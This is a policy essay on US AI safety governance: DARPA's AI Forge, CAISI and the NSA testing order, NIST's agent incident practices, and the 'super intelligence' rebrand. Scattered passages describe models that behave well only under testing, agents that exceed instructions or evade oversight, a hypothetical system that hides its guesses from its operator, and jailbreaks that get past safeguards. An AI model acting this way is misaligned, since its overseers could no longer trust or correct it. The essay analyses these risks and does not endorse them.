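The other kind is goal misgeneralization. DARPA defines it as a capability that works in training but "fails catastrophically when the model encounters a new situation", whereas alignment researchers usually mean that the capability keeps working but serves the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the player still dodged the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

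Under DARPA's definition, a team could get funding to make a system break down less often in unfamiliar conditions. That would be useful, but it wouldn't catch a system that pursues the wrong goal without breaking down, the case that worries alignment researchers most. I suspect DARPA worded the definition loosely rather than changing the meaning deliberately, because elsewhere in the report it describes agents whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent", which is the usual meaning.

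DARPA also uses "AI control" more broadly than much of the research does. Researchers at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that popularized the term, use it to mean preventing serious harm even if a model is deliberately working against its users. DARPA means any technique for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes making the model itself trustworthy. Britain's Alignment Project covers both aims but treats them as separate questions.

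DARPA defines interpretability as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI understandable to humans. This definition covers studies of a model's outward behavior as well as its internal workings. The agency seems to have learned from its Explainable AI program, since it warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful and may lead people to trust a system too much.

The report also addresses models that can detect when they are being tested. Such a model may behave well only during tests, so a good score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. DARPA wants tests whose results credibly predict performance, and estimates of rare catastrophic failures as well as averages. This is an improvement on a single headline score, because NIST's face recognition tests showed how much an average can leave out.

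The first control challenge, on steerable models, is the best news for the researchers who want AI systems to hand over to humans. DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and "proactively seek human intervention" when the stakes are high. Each method must also come with tests that give others evidence that it works. JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, would need such tests to write a handover requirement that an auditor can check. AI Forge teams should release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so JTC 21 would be free to use it.

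### The operator and the mission

DARPA's definition of control refers to "human intent", but the first challenge refers to "operator intent", and most of the report also refers to the operator. This change in wording determines whom the system has to serve.

Suppose the operator is an analyst who uses an AI system to pick out suspected fighters from phone records. If the system does exactly what she intends, it counts as well controlled, even if she has set the threshold so low that it lists hundreds of shopkeepers. The shopkeepers are human too, but the definition doesn't require anyone to consider what they would want. It also doesn't settle what the system should do if the analyst's intent conflicts with her commander's orders or with the law.

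The report treats the operator's intent as the standard and deviations from it as the problem. An army does need systems that follow orders, and a weapon that acted on its own view of the public good would be frightening. But the dispute between Anthropic and the department was partly about whether anyone other than the operator may set limits, and none of the 15 challenges addresses this.

The other change is that DARPA lists "executing actions at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight" among the things that national security applications require of AI. Many alignment researchers consider it dangerous for AI to act at that pace. Several of the program's challenges are to achieve control "without degrading mission performance", or similar wording.

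Suppose a system examines 1,000 pictures an hour and is unsure about 50 of them. An analyst needs two minutes to check each picture, so those 50 would take her 100 minutes, and she would fall further behind every hour. The army could hire a second analyst or slow the system down. If it may do neither, the developers have to make the system refer fewer pictures to her. It could keep its speed by referring 20, which would take her 40 minutes, and guessing on the other 30 without anyone seeing those guesses.

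Performance matters because soldiers will switch off a safeguard that makes their equipment useless. DARPA also accepts in one challenge that there are trade-offs between security and performance. Still, a team that found that adequate oversight makes a system 20% slower would have produced an important result but failed to meet the challenge as written.

A system that keeps learning while in use can change after its developers have tested it, and an enemy can feed it misleading data. In the report, DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks only how to make it secure. This is what Bachrach and Baratz meant by keeping a question from coming up. A researcher can get money to make continual learning safer, but a proposal to study whether some military systems should do without it would not fit the call.

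### What the challenges leave out

None of the 15 challenges deals with accidental harm to civilians by a system, error rates that differ between groups of people, unlawful orders, or conflicts that escalate because machines react too fast. DARPA mentions individual privacy in its introduction, but the closest topic in the challenges is leaks of sensitive data, for instance between classification levels. No challenge deals with when a military should not use AI at all, though some of the tests could help an official decide against a particular system.

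These gaps are consistent with who attended the workshop, but they don't prove that anyone excluded a topic. Technical researchers may have considered unlawful orders a matter for lawyers, and other defense programs may cover some of the rest. An early draft or notes from the workshop could show whether anyone raised these subjects.

Surprisingly, DARPA writes in the report of laying the groundwork for "meaningful human control" over future AI systems. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer this phrase to the wording of the Defense Department's own weapons rules. DARPA applies it to future AI in general, so it doesn't commit anyone to anything about weapons.

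### Whether companies neglect this work

DARPA's main argument for the program is that companies will not do this research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. "The market will not solve this organically," Marge wrote on a slide.

This argument is only partly convincing. AI companies already do a lot of research on interpretability, on models that recognize tests and on resisting attacks, because their customers also want reliable systems. The argument works better for subjects like keeping classified data apart or certifying a system for use in combat. It also works for research that a company could do but might not want to publish, such as a study showing that its own safeguards fail. An outside team could do that study if the company gave the team access to its models and didn't object.

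I think a better argument is that universities can't do much of this work without help. They rarely have the computing power or access to leading models, and AI Forge offers both. The first list was also much closer to current AI than most of the projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Since the results should be open, a hospital could use a better method for detecting uncertainty even though the Defense Department helped pay for it.

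In return, DARPA tells the companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The companies whose models need checking will therefore help decide how to check them. It would be foolish to leave them out, because they know the models best, but European standards committees have shown that a well-staffed company can have a lot of influence over such work. NIST's center could counter this influence by turning the best methods into neutral tests, although it has since lost authority over the testing of the most advanced models.

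### Safety research with a military purpose

The argument against AI Forge is that it ties university research on AI safety to military needs. Now that NSF's own safety program has ended, researchers who want NSF funding earmarked for interpretability have to explain how their work would help national security.

Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said in NSF's launch announcement that the program would link companies and universities with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". He expected it to benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the defense agency's version of the announcement, presents the idea that such research can speed up AI adoption as a hypothesis, while NSF, the civilian agency, presents it as a "principle" on which the program rests. If faster adoption is the goal, a finding that a system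 is not ready will look like a disappointment, even though it may be the most useful result for safety.

One of Marge's slides lists commercial AI's achievements under "The Good", its weaknesses under "The Bad" and the program under "The Remedy", much like the "one small problem" move that Widder and colleagues found in older defense calls. As with those calls, the wording is better evidence of what the department wants than of what researchers will do. A team could describe a military use in its five pages and then do the study it had already planned. Once the council announces its awards, outsiders can compare the winners' projects with their earlier papers.

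Some critics would object even if the research were excellent, because they oppose AI targeting systems however reliable they are. Supporters can answer that the armed forces will use AI anyway, and that everyone is safer if it stops and requests human input when it can't interpret its data. I find the supporters' answer stronger for any single project, but I am concerned that so few other American funding calls reserve money for these topics. Britain's Alignment Project funded similar research without requiring a military use. If NSF ran a civilian program of the same size alongside AI Forge, a researcher studying how hospital software should hand over to a doctor would not need to start with the example of an analyst examining a satellite image.

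## Who tests frontier models for the US government

In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main decisions about testing frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Department of War that specializes in codes, hacking and intercepting communications. NIST now only advises on those decisions. AI Forge may produce better ways to test AI, and NIST's testing center would still be the natural place to turn them into neutral tests, since NIST scored speech recognizers for DARPA in the 1980s.

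### How NIST's mission changed

Congress directed NIST to develop its AI Risk Management Framework, which was published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that ranks loan applicants with AI would assign responsibility for the system, work out whom it could harm, test it and act on the results. The framework lists fairness, safety, security and privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it doesn't set acceptable levels of risk, so the bank decides how many wrongful rejections are too many.

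In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST would have to change a passage that recommends giving priority to workforce diversity and inclusion when managing AI risks. The White House did not mention harmful bias, which the framework treats as a separate subject, but a cautious editor might cut some of that material as well. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a web page created in 2017 and updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

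The testing center began separately, as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Biden had just signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which named fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among AI's possible harms. The institute's 2024 strategy was to advance the science of AI safety and address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

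Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of "censorship and regulations" that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*), although the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

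| Step | Stated purpose | What it added | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Help organizations manage AI's risks to people, organizations and the environment | – | – |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Advance the science of AI safety | Tests of leading models before and after release | – |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Evaluate commercial AI and help industry develop voluntary standards | Tests of foreign AI; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of AI standards | "Safety" in the name; public safety and individual rights as separate aims |
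| Revision of the framework, ordered July 2025 | The same as in 2023 | – | Misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion |
| CAISSI, fall 2026 | Advance "Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", in the words of its name | "Super Intelligence"; innovation now comes before standards | "AI" |

The 2025 mission made the center a participant in disputes like the one between the international and European committees over what "risk" means. Working for American dominance of the standards makes it harder for the center to measure AI neutrally.

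NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National reported that the renamed group would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", though its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

These names are weak evidence of what the staff did. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI kept testing models, though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. In September 2025, for instance, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. A company choosing a model for customer service could use that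 result directly.

In May 2026 CAISI expanded its testing to more American companies. According to DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an interagency group would check models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Four weeks later, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the leading role in testing for cyberattack risks.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

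*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order signed on June 2, is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 3 covers testing frontier models.

The opening of the section puts three departments in charge of setting up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. So NIST could comment on the design, but the three departments did not have to take its advice.

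Under clause (a), they must develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. These could include finding a flaw in a bank's software and writing a program that exploits it. They must also determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. This second list does not include NIST.

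It is not entirely clear what the director determines, though grammatically it seems to be the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as the final decision on each model. In a June 26 letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, offered a third reading, in which the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the director sets only the threshold, anyone with access to the scores can work out which models pass it, but if he also rules on each model, he could make exceptions that nobody outside the classified process would see.

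Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their own defenses.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, it could give the government access from August 2, 60 days before the public could use the model. But because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could also offer only five. The period requested in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive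 order* (2026).

A bank or power company with early access to a powerful model could find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. Hickok objects to giving an intelligence agency a say in who receives that advantage.

Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit, but it limits only that section. The following week, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the order for Congress, also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would know that the government can restrict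 a model in other ways.

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a dangerous model could still go undetected. Its developer might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

### What a cyber benchmark leaves untested

The benchmark measures a capability, meaning what a model can do when told to. It doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, where a model that is weak in that capability can still be dangerous.

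Suppose the threshold is breaking into 50 of 100 test systems. Model A breaks into 70 when told to, but never exceeds its instructions. Model B breaks into 30, but in one of every 200 ordinary jobs it enters a system it was supposed to leave alone. The framework would cover only Model A, so the government would get no early access to Model B, even if customers gave it a million jobs a day and it entered off-limits systems 5,000 times a day.

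The table compares the order with CAISI's mission of June 2025, which gave examples of risks rather than a complete list.

| What someone might want to test | CAISI's 2025 mission | The classified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Yes | No |
| Hidden backdoors in foreign models | Yes | No |
| Exceeding instructions or evading human oversight | Not named | No |
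| Deceiving users | Not named | No |
| Making more errors for some groups of people than others | Not named | No |
| Handing over to a human when unsure | Not named | No |

The government could test models in ways other than the benchmark. The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with companies, so the center could still check models for biological and chemical risks. NIST also has AITE, its public platform for testing AI on specific tasks. But the order created a new procedure only for cyber capabilities. Developers have no comparable invitation to submit models before release for tests of other behavior, such as deceiving users or making up medical advice.

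It makes sense to test for hacking first because a model that can break into hospital networks could do great damage within days. Testers can also check fairly objectively whether it got in, while deception is harder to score. DARPA's early speech tests likewise measured what was easiest to count.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. In May, the Commerce Department had already removed details of the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

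Budd addressed his letter to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked both officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He did not ask them to change the order. His request left room for classified tests, which makes it harder to dismiss as opposition to the administration's security policy.

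The government finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers most leading developers or only a few.

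An Associated Press story of November 8, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the fullest account of the center's condition. The center gets $10 million a year. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and lost him within days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director.

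Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one, because it may leave no order or memo that a court or congressional committee could examine.

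Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center would test, had already called for the center to get more money and support. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

### Guidance continued

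The pause applied to evaluations, which report how a particular model performed. NIST kept publishing guidance for companies on how to test models or handle problems.

In October, the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends giving an agent access only to what it needs, telling it clearly where its task ends, and having a quick way to shut it down. It advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their security. It also recommends running drills, keeping evidence, and fixing the containment before restarting an agent.

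The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. SI stands for super intelligence, the government's new name for AI. If an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, that is not primarily a control incident, because someone instructed it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident.

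The definition covers part of what worries researchers who want AI to hand over to a human. If an operator tells an agent to ask before deleting patient records and it deletes them without asking, that could well be a control incident. If the operator never mentioned asking, and the agent deletes the wrong records while doing its best to follow instructions, it probably isn't one, even though the patients are just as badly off. As with AI Forge's definition of control, the standard is what the operator wanted.

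Two of the ten practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. Both are sensible, but the advice is awkward because the center giving it no longer publishes its own findings about models.

More guidance followed in November:

- On November 2, NIST published a report on a workshop about AI incidents that more than 400 people had attended in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) mentions plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents.
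- On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, with a focus on agents. Comments close on December 18.
- On November 24, the center released a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments close on February 22.

Uplift is how much more people can accomplish with an AI system than without it. For example, researchers could give 100 beginners a difficult laboratory task and let half of them use a chatbot. If 15 of the 50 with the chatbot succeed and 10 of the 50 without it succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points. But the result depends on what the group without the chatbot is allowed to use. If they have no internet access and only 2 succeed, the measured uplift rises to 26 points, even though the chatbot is no better. A good guideline on such choices could influence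 how every developer measures danger.

This kind of guidance is useful, and NIST invites anyone to comment on the drafts, but guidance can't replace evaluations. A hospital choosing between two models can learn from it what a careful developer should do, but not which of the two developers did it or which model failed.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

The October practices use "SI" because Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new documents. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies. The stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential,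 and rapidly advancing capabilities". Before signing, Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

This is a very direct form of control over terms, but its legal effect is small so far. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, and that "super intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the new term also covers spam filters.

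The federal change from "AI" to "SI" mostly affects people who have to find, compare and interpret documents. NIST has retitled its web pages and drafts, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". A scholar who repeats Widder and colleagues' keyword search of defense funding calls will need to search for both terms, or funding for AI will seem to collapse in late 2026. The standards committees in Europe and at ISO still write "AI". Wiley Rein warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs. A company may have to explain to an auditor that "SI incident" and "AI incident" refer to the same procedure.

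Federal agencies have mostly complied with the "superintelligence" rebrand, but not consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that announces an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

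The more serious problem is the loss of a useful distinction. "Superintelligence" has usually meant a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Under the government's definition, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders called for in early December would also cover the spam filter. Some supporters of the new name also use it differently from the government. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Hammond reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects.

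Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress and consider whether it should replace the definition of AI. Wiley Rein notes that this could change the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress adopted a definition limited to frontier systems, NIST might lose its mandate to write guidance for the much simpler systems that rank loan applicants. A broader definition would leave the mandate roughly as it is.

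### The case for the NSA and the case for public findings

The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and it can use information about secret software flaws that a civilian agency may never see. Hickok concedes that publishing the test could help an enemy work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

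These are strong reasons to keep the test questions secret but weaker reasons to keep the results secret. NIST hid its speech recordings from the teams it tested but still showed them all the scores. Cyber tests are a harder case, because criminals can use a high score to choose which model to steal or misuse. A report could leave out dangerous details and still disclose that a model passed the threshold. For refusals, deception or unequal error rates, the results seem unlikely to help an enemy enough to outweigh their value to users.

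The NSA also has its own interests in the outcome. Its work includes breaking into foreign systems, so a model that is good at finding software flaws is both a danger to assess and a tool it may want. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump issued a memorandum three days after the order telling security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. The NSA is also part of the department that designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after their dispute over contract terms. NSA staff may assess Anthropic's models fairly, but nobody outside could confirm it because the threshold and scores are secret.

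Budd argues that open findings help other researchers build on the work and businesses avoid insecure models. Hickok compares AI with drugs and cars, for which the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can later examine. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify American AI, which seems right, since they are among the NSA's targets.

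Testing by a civilian body is not necessarily open, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that the AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers. Both of the CAISI evaluations that Budd cited covered DeepSeek's models. Publishing a Chinese competitor's faults does not hurt American companies. The center needs more independence to publish a damaging result about a company that gives it access voluntarily and could withdraw that access.

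### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, or roughly $80 million a year. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, and nothing is spent on computing, CAISI could afford 40 people and the British institute 320. The £27 million in the British institute's Alignment Project would pay for CAISI for more than three years.

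In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute continued publishing afterward. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. It covered hacking, chemistry and biology, how well safeguards hold up, and whether models have abilities that could help them escape human control. The testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute can report such findings without disclosing the exact attacks.

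Britain has narrowed its agenda too. In February 2025, four months before the US renamed its own institute, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Like CAISI, the British institute depends on companies' cooperation and can't block a model's release.

Britain differs mainly in how it combines civilian control with secret expertise. Its institute belongs to the science and technology department and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Intelligence specialists can therefore contribute to the tests while the department remains responsible for the institute and its publications. The United States would come fairly close to this arrangement if the NSA and CAISI worked together and published as much as possible, as Budd requests.
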